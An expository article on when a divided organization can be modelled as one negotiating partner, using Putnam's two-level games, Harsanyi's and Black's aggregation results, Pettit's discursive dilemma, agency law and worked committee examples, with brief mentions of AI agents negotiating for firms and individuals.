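# Treating a Divided Organization as a Negotiating Partner with One Set of Preferences

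## What it means to give a whole organization one set of preferences

Much bargaining takes place between representatives. A purchasing manager negotiates for a firm, an official for a trade union, and a minister for a government, and the terms they agree to affect other people. The *principal* is the person or group on whose behalf a representative negotiates. The *representative* may be a human or an AI agent, which here means a language model with authority to make offers and sometimes to close a deal. When the principal is a group, its *members* are the people or factions inside it. Members have their own preferences and often disagree about what a good deal would be.

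A negotiator dealing with an organization has to estimate what it wants and what it will accept. That estimate is a *partner model*. It may be only an impression (they care about price, they dislike long contracts) or an explicit formula in a program. The simplest partner models treat a firm, union or government as one person, as people do when they say "the ministry wants this" or "the company would never accept that." This shorthand is sometimes harmless and sometimes leads the negotiator to make the wrong offer. People who study bargaining disagree about when and why that happens.

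Firms and private individuals now let AI agents do some of their negotiating. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes Walmart's use of agents from the company Pactum for small purchases across thousands of suppliers, and names Boeing and BP among the large buyers that use similar software for procurement talks. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) traces the Walmart claim to Pactum's own website. NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026) reports that a retired man in Houston had Muse, an agent made by Meta, cancel one subscription and bargain down the price of another, saving him about $500 a year. An agent can probably treat a subscription company as a single seller, because its staff are unlikely to call a meeting over one customer's discount, but this approach may not work for a contract that three departments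 have to approve.

### Utility, no deal and ratification

A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible deal a number, with higher numbers for more preferred deals. A *unitary model* gives a whole group one utility function. Liang and Xu use a pure unitary model in their tests of AI negotiators. The buyer and the seller are both firms, but each has a single profit formula, and the contract is settled once the two agents agree. Liang and Xu left out the approval layers and human sign-off that surround such systems in practice because they wanted to measure bargaining skill alone. That choice is sensible for their purpose, but it removes the step at which divisions within a firm would cause problems.

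The *no-deal outcome* is what each member gets if the offer fails, and it can differ from member to member. The political scientist Robert Putnam observes that in a wage dispute a worker whose spouse also earns should be more willing to strike than a sole breadwinner, because that worker has less to lose without a contract, even though both would sign the same one. A party's *reservation value* is the lowest value at which it prefers a deal to no deal. Scoring every offer as a gain or loss compared with no deal is convenient because it makes each member's reservation value zero, so a member has reason to accept any offer with a positive score.

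*Ratification* is the approval that a group must give before its representative's deal takes effect, and the *ratification rule* determines whose approval is needed, such as that of a majority, every member, or one executive. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) uses the term for any process, formal or informal, that a group needs in order to endorse or carry out an agreement. Ratification can therefore fail without a vote, as when a government accepts an austerity programme from the International Monetary Fund and the country's labour unions then withhold the cooperation it depends on. Some principals skip this step. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a pilot marketplace inside the company, AI agents for 69 employees struck 186 deals over real belongings without going back to the employees for approval. Each agent represented one person, who had agreed in advance to honour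 the result.

When a group does have to ratify an offer, it votes on the offer as it stands. Putnam counts any amendment as a rejection, because it reopens the talks with the other side. Members therefore compare the offer with no deal, not with a better offer they can imagine. Putnam cites Congresswoman Lynn Martin, who supported the 1986 tax reform bill despite her worries about it because the alternative at the time was no reform.

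### A committee of three

Suppose a software supplier is negotiating with a firm whose buying committee has three members, from finance, engineering and legal. The supplier can make one of three offers. For each offer, the table shows each member's gain over no deal, in some common unit, the average gain, and the result under two ratification rules.

| Offer | Finance | Engineering | Legal | Average | Majority vote | Unanimity |
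|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | −1 | −2 | 3 | fails, 1 to 2 | fails |
| B | +1 | +1 | −5 | −1 | passes, 2 to 1 | fails |
| C | +2 | +2 | +2 | 2 | passes, 3 to 0 | passes |

A supplier whose unitary model averages the members' values for each offer will rank A first and C second. It will expect the firm to refuse B, because B's average is below zero. If the committee decides by majority, the supplier is wrong about both A and B, since A will fail and B will pass. If the committee needs unanimity, the supplier is right that B will fail, but it will still open with A, which two of the three members will veto.

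The average and the vote give different results for A because only the average reflects the size of finance's gain. In the average, the gain of 12 outweighs the losses of 1 and 2, but in the committee finance has only one vote of three. If finance's gain were 1,200 instead of 12, the average for A would rise to 399, and the committee would still reject it 2 to 1.

The table assumes that members vote yes whenever they gain, that nobody rejects a good offer in the hope of a better one later, and, most important, that finance cannot share its gains. If finance could give 2 units to engineering and 3 to legal, it would keep 7, those two departments would each end up 1 unit ahead, and A would pass unanimously. The case for unitary models depends a good deal on how often real organizations manage to compensate members this way.

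Averaging is also only one way to get a single number for a group. The median of the three gains is −1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, which matches the majority result on every offer. The lowest gain is −2 for A, −5 for B and 2 for C, which matches the result under unanimity. If the head of finance decides alone, finance's own gains predict the result, and all three offers pass. A single utility function can therefore forecast this committee correctly, but to choose the right one, the supplier has to know the ratification rule and something about how the members differ, facts that a unitary model was supposed to make unnecessary.

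If the gains are in money, the average is a reasonable measure of what would benefit the firm. A is worth 9 to the firm in total and C is worth 6, so the firm's owners might well want their committee to take A. The mistake is to use the average to predict what the committee will approve.

### Two costs

One problem is that the negotiator makes offers the group will not ratify. The supplier proposes A, the buyer's representative takes it to the committee in good faith, and the committee votes it down. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection*, which means failing to deliver on a deal because it was not ratified. He distinguishes it from deliberate breach by someone who never meant to keep the bargain or found it profitable to break it. In one of his examples, the United States agreed during the Kennedy Round of trade talks to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but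 Congress did not ratify the change.

A negotiator who pictures the other side as one person has no good way to understand a failed ratification vote. A person who agrees on Monday and refuses on Friday has changed their mind or was lying, so the negotiator will tend to distrust the representative or demand penalties, when it would be more useful to find out who voted no. Even a negotiator with a better picture can struggle, because, as Putnam points out, a representative may disguise a deliberate breach as a failed vote. He also notes that negotiators who knew for certain what each group would ratify would never send home an agreement that was going to lose. The wasted offer can therefore be blamed at least partly on the partner model.

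The other problem is that the supplier fails to propose some deals the committee would have ratified. B would have passed under majority rule, but the supplier's model gave it a negative score, so the supplier did not propose it. If B earns the supplier more than C does, the supplier settles for less than it could have had. If the supplier would lose money on C, the talks end without a deal, although both sides would have approved B. This error is harder to notice than proposing A. When the committee votes A down, some people are annoyed, and a supplier that learns from its rejections will eventually stop offering it. The committee never sees B, so the supplier gets no such feedback about it.

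An example in Putnam shows that the second problem can arise without averaging. Suppose that, of the people who must ratify one of two possible agreements, 45 percent would accept only the first, 45 percent would accept only the second, and 10 percent would accept either but prefer the second. Either agreement would pass with 55 percent if the alternative were no deal, although the second would beat the first 55 to 45 in a direct vote between them. Putnam warns that a government that ties its negotiators to fixed instructions in such a case may exclude an outcome that both countries would have ratified. An outsider negotiating with the country can exclude the same outcome by deciding that the country "wants the second agreement".

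Putnam quotes a complaint by Jimmy Carter that includes both kinds of loss. Thirty-four of the hundred senators can block a treaty, and Carter thought this had led to the rejection of many worthy agreements and kept many other treaties from ever coming up for ratification. He was objecting to the two-thirds rule itself, not to anyone's misjudgment of the Senate. But a foreign government that ignored the rule would suffer the first loss, and one that overestimated the Senate's resistance would cause itself the second.

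### Two errors that are easy to confuse with this one

A negotiator can misjudge what a single person wants. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this error in AI agents that traded books on behalf of the company's employees. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its person's own ranking on 61 percent of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. Those agents were estimating the preferences of the people they represented, not those of a counterpart, but the error is of the same kind, and the remedy is to learn more about the person. In the committee example, a supplier who believed that engineering would lose 1 from offer B, when it actually gains 1, would wrongly expect B to fail, even if the supplier understood majority voting perfectly. The error in a unitary model is different, because a supplier who averages the nine numbers in the table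 can be wrong about A and B even when every number is correct.

A negotiator can also mistake the representative's own wishes for the group's. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus. He was reluctant in public, but Putnam reports that he privately favoured the policy and let the other governments push him into it. Opponents of the stimulus in Germany included the Finance Ministry, the smaller party in the governing coalition and much of the banking world. A foreign negotiator who learned Schmidt's private opinion and treated it as Germany's position would have badly underestimated how hard it would be to get the stimulus approved there.

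This error produces a different pattern of wrong forecasts. If the committee's representative comes from finance and the supplier reads her enthusiasm as the firm's, it will expect both A and B to pass. Under majority rule, it will be wrong about A and right about B. If she comes from engineering, the supplier will be right about all three offers, but only by luck, because engineering happens to be the *pivotal member* on A and B, the one whose vote decides whether the offer passes. Under unanimity, the supplier would be wrong about B, because legal could block it alone.

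### Four views of the simplification

Putnam describes the assumption that each side is a single actor as "often radically misleading", a point he credits to earlier work on labour negotiations by Richard Walton and Robert McKersie. There are four main views on when the assumption is good enough. The first is that an outsider may treat a group as a single agent so long as its leadership, its procedures or payments among its members make its choices steady enough to predict. The second is that the negotiator should start from the group's ratification rule and work out its win-set, meaning all the deals it would ratify under that rule. The third is that the other side is itself a negotiation, in which members trade favours and change their positions while the outside talks go on, so an offer can alter the votes it depends on. The fourth and most sceptical view comes from social choice theory,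 the study of how individual rankings combine into group decisions. It holds that a divided group may have no single preference to discover, however much the negotiator learns about its members.

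## The view that a group can be treated as one agent

People who defend the unitary model claim that an organization behaves regularly enough for an outsider to predict it much as one predicts a person. A firm that has bought software on similar terms for ten years, for example, will probably do so again next year, even if half its committee has changed. Defenders rarely claim that an organization's members agree with each other, but they regard its internal quarrels as mostly not the outsider's business. The philosopher Christian List notes in *Do group agents have free will?* (2025) that people commonly treat corporations, courts and states as agents that bear responsibility over and above their individual members.

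The arguments for treating a group as one agent come from welfare economics, voting theory, philosophy, law and statistics. They do not all support the same utility function, and two of them contradict each other. Each depends on a condition that a given group may not meet.

### A weighted sum of the members

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the best-known mathematical argument. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered choices between lotteries, which here means options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state his theorem with three conditions:

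- Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In practice this means that the member ranks all lotteries consistently, and that some utility function reproduces the ranking when one takes its expected value.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- The group respects unanimity (the Pareto principle). If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If at least one member prefers the first option and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

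It follows that the group's utility for any lottery *p* is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utility functions, the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive numbers, and b is a constant. The sum follows from the conditions, although none of them involves adding utilities. A negotiator can read the weights as measures of influence, with no ethical meaning. If a firm chooses consistently and never refuses what everyone in it wants, this formula fully describes its choices, and the negotiator only has to estimate the weights. For the three-member buying committee, weights of 0.05 for finance, 0.9 for engineering and 0.05 for legal give scores of −0.4 for offer A, +0.7 for B and +2 for C, which match the majority vote on all three.

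In a note to the paper, Harsanyi explains that by "social" preferences he always means one individual's value judgments about social welfare, so he was not describing how committees behave. One person can reasonably be asked to be consistent, but critics of unitary models dispute that committees are. Majority voting can break the second condition. Offer B gave finance +1, engineering +1 and legal −5, and it passed. Suppose another offer, D, gives finance +1, engineering −5 and legal +1, and also passes. Now the supplier proposes a contract that will turn into B or D with equal chances, perhaps because a regulator has yet to decide which department must handle customer data. Finance still expects +1, but engineering and legal each expect −2, so the contract fails 1 to 2. Anyone who satisfied the axioms and preferred both B and D to no deal would accept this contract too. No weights can reproduce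 these three votes, because the weighted sum for the contract is always halfway between the sums for B and D.

Payments between members could have won approval for offer A, and they can also restore consistency, most clearly under unanimity. If the departments can cheaply compensate one another in money, they will approve every offer with a positive total and refuse every offer with a negative one. B, D and the coin toss each total −3, so all three fail. An equal-weight average then correctly predicts the committee's decisions. A family firm whose owners share the profits may come close to this, but a ministry whose departments cannot move money between their budgets will not.

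The theorem also requires the members to agree on probabilities. Suppose that two departments, finance and engineering, must both approve a contract whose price depends on future usage. It gives finance +2 if usage stays flat and −3 if usage grows, and gives engineering the reverse. Finance thinks there is an 80 percent chance that usage will stay flat, and engineering thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it will grow. Each expects a gain of 1, so both vote yes. But the two gains add up to −1 whatever happens, so a supplier who uses equal weights and any single forecast will expect a refusal. Mongin and Pivato show more generally that if two members have different utility functions but rank at least one pair of options alike, a consistent group preference that respects unanimity can exist only if both members assign the same probabilities to events. The condition is slightly less strict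 for larger groups. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler show that the group's utilities and beliefs can both be weighted sums of its members' if the group has to respect unanimity only in certain cases. That restriction may suit a planner who thinks a bet based on conflicting forecasts is foolish, but it does not help the supplier, because the two departments will still approve the contract.

Even when every condition holds, the weights can be unequal, and their size depends on the scale the modeller chose for each member's utility, so the theorem does not justify a simple average. The theorem also requires members to be able to rank all the options. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) relaxes that requirement by giving an undecided member a set of utility functions. The result is a weighted sum for each combination of the members' functions, so a negotiator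 facing undecided members may get conflicting forecasts from different sums.

### The median member

Another way to get a single utility function, drawn from voting theory, is to use one member's. In a 1948 paper, the economist Duncan Black studied committees whose options lie along one line, such as a school-leaving age or a price. He assumed that each member has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side, a pattern economists call *single-peaked* preferences. Under majority rule, the median member's favourite then cannot lose to any other option, as Vlek (2009) explains in *Duncan Black*, a set of lecture slides on the paper.

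Suppose a committee of five has to settle only the length of a contract. Its members' favourite lengths are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 9 years. Three years beats anything shorter because the members who want 3, 7 and 9 all prefer it, and it beats anything longer because the members who want 1, 2 and 3 all prefer it. As Vlek points out, the exact shape of the members' preferences does not affect the winner. If the last member wanted 90 years instead of 9, three years would still win. The supplier therefore needs to understand only the member who wants three years and can ignore how strongly the others feel.

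Now suppose the committee has to ratify an offer, and the firm gets a one-year renewal if the talks fail. In the table, an offer's score for each member is how many years closer it is to that member's favourite than the renewal is.

| Offer | Wants 1 | Wants 2 | Wants 3 (median) | Wants 7 | Wants 9 | Average | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +3 | +0.6 | passes, 3 to 2 |
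| 6 years | −5 | −3 | −1 | +5 | +5 | +0.2 | fails, 2 to 3 |

The committee votes as its median member does on both offers, while the average of the members' preferences gives the wrong prediction for the six-year contract. This is probably the strongest case for treating a divided group as one agent, since one utility function predicts the committee's votes even though its members disagree a great deal.

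But the match depends on more than single-peaked preferences. Rothstein (1991), in *Representative Voter Theorems*, found that the median member's preference decides a vote between two options if one of them is that member's overall favourite, or if everyone's preferences have a kind of symmetry, "but not in general". The preferences in the table are symmetric, because a year too long is exactly as bad as a year too short. Suppose instead that the median member hates annual renewals and prefers six years to one. Suppose also that the member who wants seven years is replaced by one who wants four and whose budget runs out after that, so this member prefers one year to six. The median member now votes for the six-year contract over the one-year contract, but it fails 2 to 3. Rothstein also studied a condition under which some member's preference always matches the majority's. It holds if the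 members can be ordered so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one of them is grouped at one end. For example, a committee meets this condition if it always divides between its more cautious and less cautious members, even if the dividing point changes from one question to the next.

Black's result also requires a single issue decided by simple majority. Most contracts vary in price, length and liability, and the member in the middle on price may be at the extreme on liability. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the median result does not extend to several dimensions, where one majority can prefer offer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. As a partial substitute, they show that under certain conditions no alternative can win 64 percent of the votes against the outcome that the average voter likes best. This gives some support to averaging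 members' preferences in groups that need a large majority to change course, but it does not show that the average voter's favourite could win 64 percent against no deal.

If the voting threshold is higher than a simple majority, the supplier would have to use a different member's utility function depending on what happens when talks fail, even when the options lie on one line. Suppose the committee of five needs four votes. If no deal means a one-year renewal, the member who wants two years decides whether any longer offer passes. If no deal means a ten-year extension, the member who wants seven years decides whether any shorter offer passes. According to *May's theorem in one dimension*, simple majority is the only threshold rule that guarantees a fully consistent group ranking here, and only with an odd number of voters.

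### Organizations that reason as a body

Harsanyi and Black build the group's preference from its members' preferences. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a well-organized group can hold views of its own, including some that every member rejects. He developed this argument partly with List. In one of his examples, the employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

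| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every employee reasons correctly and opposes the sacrifice, yet a majority accepts each of the three reasons for it. If the company votes on the sacrifice itself, it rejects it unanimously, but if a chairperson takes a vote on each reason and derives the conclusion from the results, the company approves it. Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow its members' votes on every question or ensure that its positions are consistent, but it cannot be sure of doing both.

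Pettit argues that groups with a lasting purpose will usually choose consistency. As such a group makes more decisions, its past decisions will eventually imply an answer to a new question. He imagines a political party that promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September about other spending. A majority could vote to increase that too, even if each member's own views were consistent. But a party that announced all three positions would become a laughing-stock, and neither its followers nor outsiders would take its stated purpose seriously. So it has to let its earlier decisions limit later ones, at least most of the time. Pettit concludes that a group which disciplines itself in this way has the rational unity that people expect of an agent.

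This gives a negotiator a reason to study the organization's policies and past decisions before its people. Pettit lists committees that award contracts among the groups that must decide on fixed considerations. An outsider who privately asked the three employees about the pay sacrifice would hear three refusals and predict a rejection. But if the company votes reason by reason, an outsider who knew its procedure and the majority view on each reason would correctly predict approval.

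The same example violates Harsanyi's unanimity condition, because the company chooses something that all its members oppose. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a blog post about how an AI system should combine people's preferences, calls it slightly ridiculous to say that a group does not prefer what every member prefers. Pettit thinks sensible organizations can end up with such preferences. A supplier therefore cannot rely on both Harsanyi's argument and Pettit's for the same firm.

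Pettit's group agents also have less detailed preferences than a utility function would describe. He accepts that these groups do not form degrees of belief and desire as animals do. They make yes-or-no judgments and form intentions, mostly within the narrow area of their shared purpose. A supplier who knows a firm's commitments may be able to predict that the firm will refuse to store data abroad, but will not know from them how large a discount would compensate the firm for an extra year of contract.

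The argument depends on the organization keeping to its procedure. Pettit allows that a group may drop an earlier commitment, or even live with an inconsistency, as long as it does not make a habit of it. General consistency is enough for his purpose, but a supplier negotiating a single contract may encounter an exception. Members can also manipulate the procedure. Employee A, who opposes the sacrifice, could vote "no" on whether the danger is serious despite believing that it is. The employees would then reject that reason 2 to 1 and keep their pay rise. An outsider who predicted the decision from their sincere opinions would be wrong, and Pettit's view of the group as a single reasoning body would not explain why.

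### A representative whose signature binds

An outsider may not need to predict how an organization's members will behave if the law will hold the organization to whatever its representative signs. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) sets out the relevant American rules. A representative has *actual authority* if she reasonably believes, from what the organization has conveyed to her, that it wants her to act as she does. She has *apparent authority* if the outsider reasonably believes that she may act for the organization, and that belief is traceable to the organization's own words or conduct. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) likewise distinguishes the two by whose reasonable belief matters.

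Suppose a firm has honoured every contract its purchasing manager has signed for five years. After an internal argument, the committee privately decides that anything above $50,000 needs its approval, and the manager signs an $80,000 contract anyway. She has exceeded her actual authority and failed in her duty to the firm. But a supplier who had no way of knowing about the new limit would have a strong argument that the contract binds the firm, even if finance, engineering and legal had all opposed it. A firm can also be liable without having presented anyone as its representative. Under the American Law Institute's rule on estoppel, a firm that knows a supplier wrongly believes someone represents it, and may act on that belief, must take reasonable steps to correct the mistake or risk being liable for the supplier's losses.

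The supplier's belief has to come from something the firm did. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent, so a manager's own assurance that she has the power to sign is not enough. In the New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al vs Sky Zone*, a child broke a leg at a trampoline park, and the park tried to hold the child's parent to a waiver that someone else had signed. The court refused to accept, on the evidence so far, that the park had a right to rely on that person's apparent authority.

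Apparent authority also ends when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe in it. A supplier who hears a manager say "I have to take this to the committee" can hardly claim that the manager's signature was final. Trade unions and legislatures usually announce that they must ratify a deal, so the doctrine is little help with the groups whose divisions matter most. It covers deals that need no ratification or whose ratification step the outsider had no reason to suspect.

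Within that range a unitary model is reasonable, but the supplier has to predict what the manager will sign, so it needs her utility function rather than the firm's. A binding signature also does not guarantee willing performance. Engineers who opposed a product can be slow to install it, much as Putnam's labour unions withheld their cooperation from an austerity programme. An AI representative raises a further difficulty because, according to Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency law, a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense even when it serves as an intermediary. A supplier that bargains with a firm's software would want some other basis for holding the firm to the result, such as an advance promise like the one employees gave in Anthropic's Project Deal.

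### Too few answers to model everyone

A supplier may accept that the committee's members want different things and still treat the committee as one agent, because it has too little evidence to model each member. Suppose each offer specifies price, contract length, liability and technical support. A simple utility function needs a weight for each of these four terms and a threshold for acceptance. Modeling three members separately therefore requires twelve weights and three thresholds, as well as the ratification rule. After six offers, the supplier has only six yes-or-no answers and may not know how each member voted.

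Research on learning preferences from choices gives this argument some support. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that a learner can efficiently predict new comparisons between two options if the comparisons reflect one linear utility function, and under some conditions even if the answers contain errors. Accepting or rejecting an offer is such a comparison, between the offer and no deal. Learning is harder when the data come from several types of chooser. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) proves that, for a standard model with two or more types, different parameter values can sometimes fit the same data equally well yet lead to completely different decisions. That model uses rankings by individuals, whereas a supplier sees only the group's answer and so probably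 has a harder task.

A supplier that has seen the committee of three refuse A and accept C cannot tell whether the committee decides by majority or unanimity, and the two rules give opposite results for B. A single utility function that gives engineering most of the weight also fits both answers, but it predicts that B will pass, which is wrong if the committee requires unanimity. It is reasonable to start with this simpler model when data are scarce, though the scarcity does not make the model more accurate.

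The advantage of the single function is also a matter of degree. *Preference Identification* (2018) shows that no finite set of choices can settle even one person's preferences without added assumptions. The 2020 paper on mixtures finds that models with two types are identifiable except in special cases, and *Comparison-Based Choices* (2017) gives a method for recovering a mixed population's choice behaviour. The learner has to choose the questions for this method, and the number needed grows somewhat faster than the number of options, so few suppliers could ask a buyer enough questions to use it.

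How far a supplier can trust its single function depends on how it plans to use it. Ge and colleagues found that a learner who only observes comparisons may predict similar ones well without recovering the true weights. Such predictions are good enough for a supplier that wants to know whether the firm will renew on the usual terms, provided that the same people decide under the same rule. A supplier that wants to design a new package, such as one that trades a higher price for more liability cover, needs the true weights. Ge and colleagues show that a learner can recover them by choosing which comparisons to ask about. In a negotiation, though, the supplier has to ask by making offers, and it may have to honour any offer the firm accepts.

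## The view that the ratification rule is what must be modelled

A supplier that has fitted one utility function to a firm's past decisions may have to start again when the firm changes who approves contracts. People who hold the second view think the supplier should begin with the approval process, finding out who has to ratify a deal and what each of them gets if the talks fail. The supplier can then work out which offers would pass without having to assign preferences to the firm as a whole.

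### Bargaining on two levels

Putnam calls this kind of negotiation a *two-level game*. At Level I, the representatives of two groups bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, the members of each group decide separately whether to ratify it. The groups might be two nations, a union and an employer, or two chambers of a legislature whose delegates are settling a joint bill. To keep the model simple, Putnam at first assumes that each group has one representative, who has no preferences of her own and only wants a deal her members will accept.

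In practice the two levels overlap. Members usually argue about their position before the talks begin, and a representative may test an idea at home before she agrees to it. Sometimes the prospect of rejection alone ends the talks. Putnam notes that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted a secret exchange of arms for hostages, but the negotiations collapsed once the public learned of them.

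The win-set contains every offer that would pass. To find it, take each offer x and list the members who would gain from it compared with no deal:

S(x) = {i : Uᵢ(x) > Uᵢ(no deal)}

Here Uᵢ is the utility function of member i. The offer belongs to the win-set if the members in S(x) are enough to ratify it. If the rule requires q votes, then:

Win-set = {x : S(x) has at least q members}

In the committee of three, only finance gains from offer A, finance and engineering gain from B, and all three departments gain from C. The win-set is therefore B and C under majority rule (q = 2), and C alone under unanimity (q = 3). If the head of finance decides alone, the win-set contains all three offers, because each benefits finance.

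The win-set also depends on what happens without a deal. Suppose the maker of the firm's current software withdraws it, so that going without a deal becomes 3 units worse for each department. Each department's gain from any deal then rises by 3. Offer A is now worth +15 to finance, +2 to engineering and +1 to legal, while B is worth +4, +4 and −2.

| Ratification rule | Win-set before | Win-set after the software is withdrawn |
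|---|---|---|
| Majority | B, C | A, B, C |
| Unanimity | C | A, C |
| Finance decides alone | A, B, C | A, B, C |

The supplier has not improved any of its offers, but A would now pass under every rule. Putnam's general point is that the less members would lose from having no agreement, the smaller their win-set.

A deal has to lie in both sides' win-sets. If the supplier's own managers would approve only A and B, the original committee and the supplier can agree on B under majority rule but on nothing under unanimity. Putnam applies this idea to the talks between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands. One government or the other rejected several tentative agreements for domestic reasons, and he thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

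A defender of unitary models could reply that the win-set amounts to a utility function that scores offers 1 if they would pass and 0 if they wouldn't. That function forecasts the committee's votes only because the supplier has already worked them out from the members and the rule. It also fails when an offer's outcome is uncertain. The earlier contract with equal chances of becoming B or D should score 1, since B and D each score 1, but the committee votes it down.

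### What changes the size of a win-set

Putnam names three influences on the size of a win-set: the members' preferences and possible coalitions, their institutions, and the strategies of the negotiators.

Members can disagree in two ways. On some issues they all want the same thing and differ only in how much they would risk to get it. Most workers in a wage dispute want higher pay, for example, but some are more willing to strike than others. A better pay offer then makes ratification more likely. On other issues, a change that wins some members' support loses the support of others. In Putnam's example from 1919, some American opponents of the Versailles Treaty wanted tougher terms for Germany and its allies, while others wanted milder ones.

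Disagreement of this second kind can make a group easier to reach a deal with. In the earlier example of a group split almost evenly between two agreements, both were in the win-set. If 90 percent would accept only the first and 10 percent would accept either, the second is no longer in the win-set. Putnam concludes that a divided government may be better able to reach an international deal than one committed to a single policy.

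The number of members who take part also matters. A controversy can draw in people who have little to lose if there is no deal, and Putnam thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal talks. Negotiations over several issues are also harder because the members who care most about an issue often hold the most extreme position on it. In the American preparations for the Law of the Sea talks, the Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. If each department could set the country's position on its own issue, the combined package would almost certainly be unacceptable abroad. Putnam therefore asks how many votes a representative gains or loses by giving way on one issue to get more on another. For this purpose, he treats two packages as equivalent if they win the same number of votes, even if one is worth far more to the country.

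Institutions affect the win-set through the number of votes needed and the way members cast them. A higher threshold can only remove offers from the win-set. Strong party discipline usually enlarges it, since the representative can count on more votes. After Congress refused to abolish the American Selling Price, a 1974 trade act guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future agreements, which reassured foreign governments that Congress would not rewrite a deal piece by piece. Informal customs can have similar effects. In Putnam's account, Japan's custom of seeking the broadest possible consensus before acting gives it a smaller win-set than a country that needs only a bare majority.

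Negotiators can try to enlarge a win-set. The Carter administration offered wavering senators public works projects, among other things, to win their votes for the Panama Canal Treaty. A popular leader may need fewer such inducements. Some members of the United Auto Workers said they neither understood nor agreed with a profit-sharing plan but would accept it because their president, Walter Reuther, wanted it. Each negotiator wants the other side's win-set to be as large as possible but has mixed feelings about his own, because a representative with little room to make concessions can sometimes get better terms.

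The supplier can use the same reasoning to decide which department to offer a concession. To get A through the committee by majority vote, it needs one more vote. Extra technical support worth 2 units to engineering turns that department's loss of 1 into a gain of 1, and A passes 2 to 1. A discount worth 20 units to finance changes no votes, although it raises the committee's average gain ten times as much. Putnam says that negotiators should value a concession by how much it helps ratification and aim it at undecided members. He suggests that how often real negotiators target concessions this way would be a crucial test between unitary and two-level models, but he does not carry it out.

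### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam developed the framework to explain an economic agreement between governments. After the first oil shock, the Carter administration and several weaker economies wanted the United States, Germany and Japan to act as "locomotives" by stimulating demand. The Germans and Japanese objected that careful economic managers should not have to rescue spendthrifts. Schmidt also complained about American oil imports and the falling dollar, while Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress. According to *The Evolution of the G-7 and Economic Policy Coordination*, leaders set growth targets at the 1977 London summit, but their countries missed them.

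At Bonn the next year, the leaders agreed on a package in which each of the three main governments promised something that others had been demanding. Each government had people inside it who already wanted to do what it promised. The table follows Putnam's account.

| Country | Main promise | Supporters at home | Opponents at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Fiscal stimulus of 1 percent of national product | Chancellor's Office, Economics Ministry, Social Democrats, trade unions | Finance Ministry, Free Democrats, business and banks |
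| Japan | New efforts to reach 7 percent growth | Trade ministry, Economic Planning Agency, business interests, some politicians in the ruling party | Finance Ministry |
| United States | Free domestic oil prices from controls by the end of 1980 | Senior economic officials | The president's closest political aides, opponents in Congress |

The deal also had smaller parts. France and Britain accepted the Tokyo Round of trade talks, Japan promised to encourage imports and restrain exports, and the United States promised in general terms to fight inflation.

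In early 1978, some German officials argued privately that more stimulus would be good for Germany, especially with an election due in 1980, but they had little hope of overcoming their opponents. The summit gave them an argument and a package that they could not have produced alone. In Japan, supporters of expansion used American pressure in the same way against the Finance Ministry. One Finance Ministry official called the result "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while a trade ministry official put it at fifty-fifty. American negotiators occasionally asked foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports.

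The package could also change votes without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators favour freeing oil prices and 60 oppose it, but 15 of the opponents would accept it in return for more export jobs. Those jobs depend on growth abroad, which the legislature cannot create by itself, so the proposal fails. If foreign governments promise to stimulate their economies, the combined deal passes 55 to 45. Putnam calls this *synergistic linkage* and regards it as a crucial part of the Bonn agreement.

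A negotiator who gave Germany a single utility function in early 1978 would probably have concluded from its public position that it did not want a stimulus. The negotiator might then have dropped the demand, or offered Germany far more than necessary. The negotiator would have missed that some people in the German government wanted to say yes and needed help getting the policy approved. Putnam argues that agreement was possible only because a powerful minority in each government favoured the policy demanded from abroad, and that this minority would have lost without foreign pressure.

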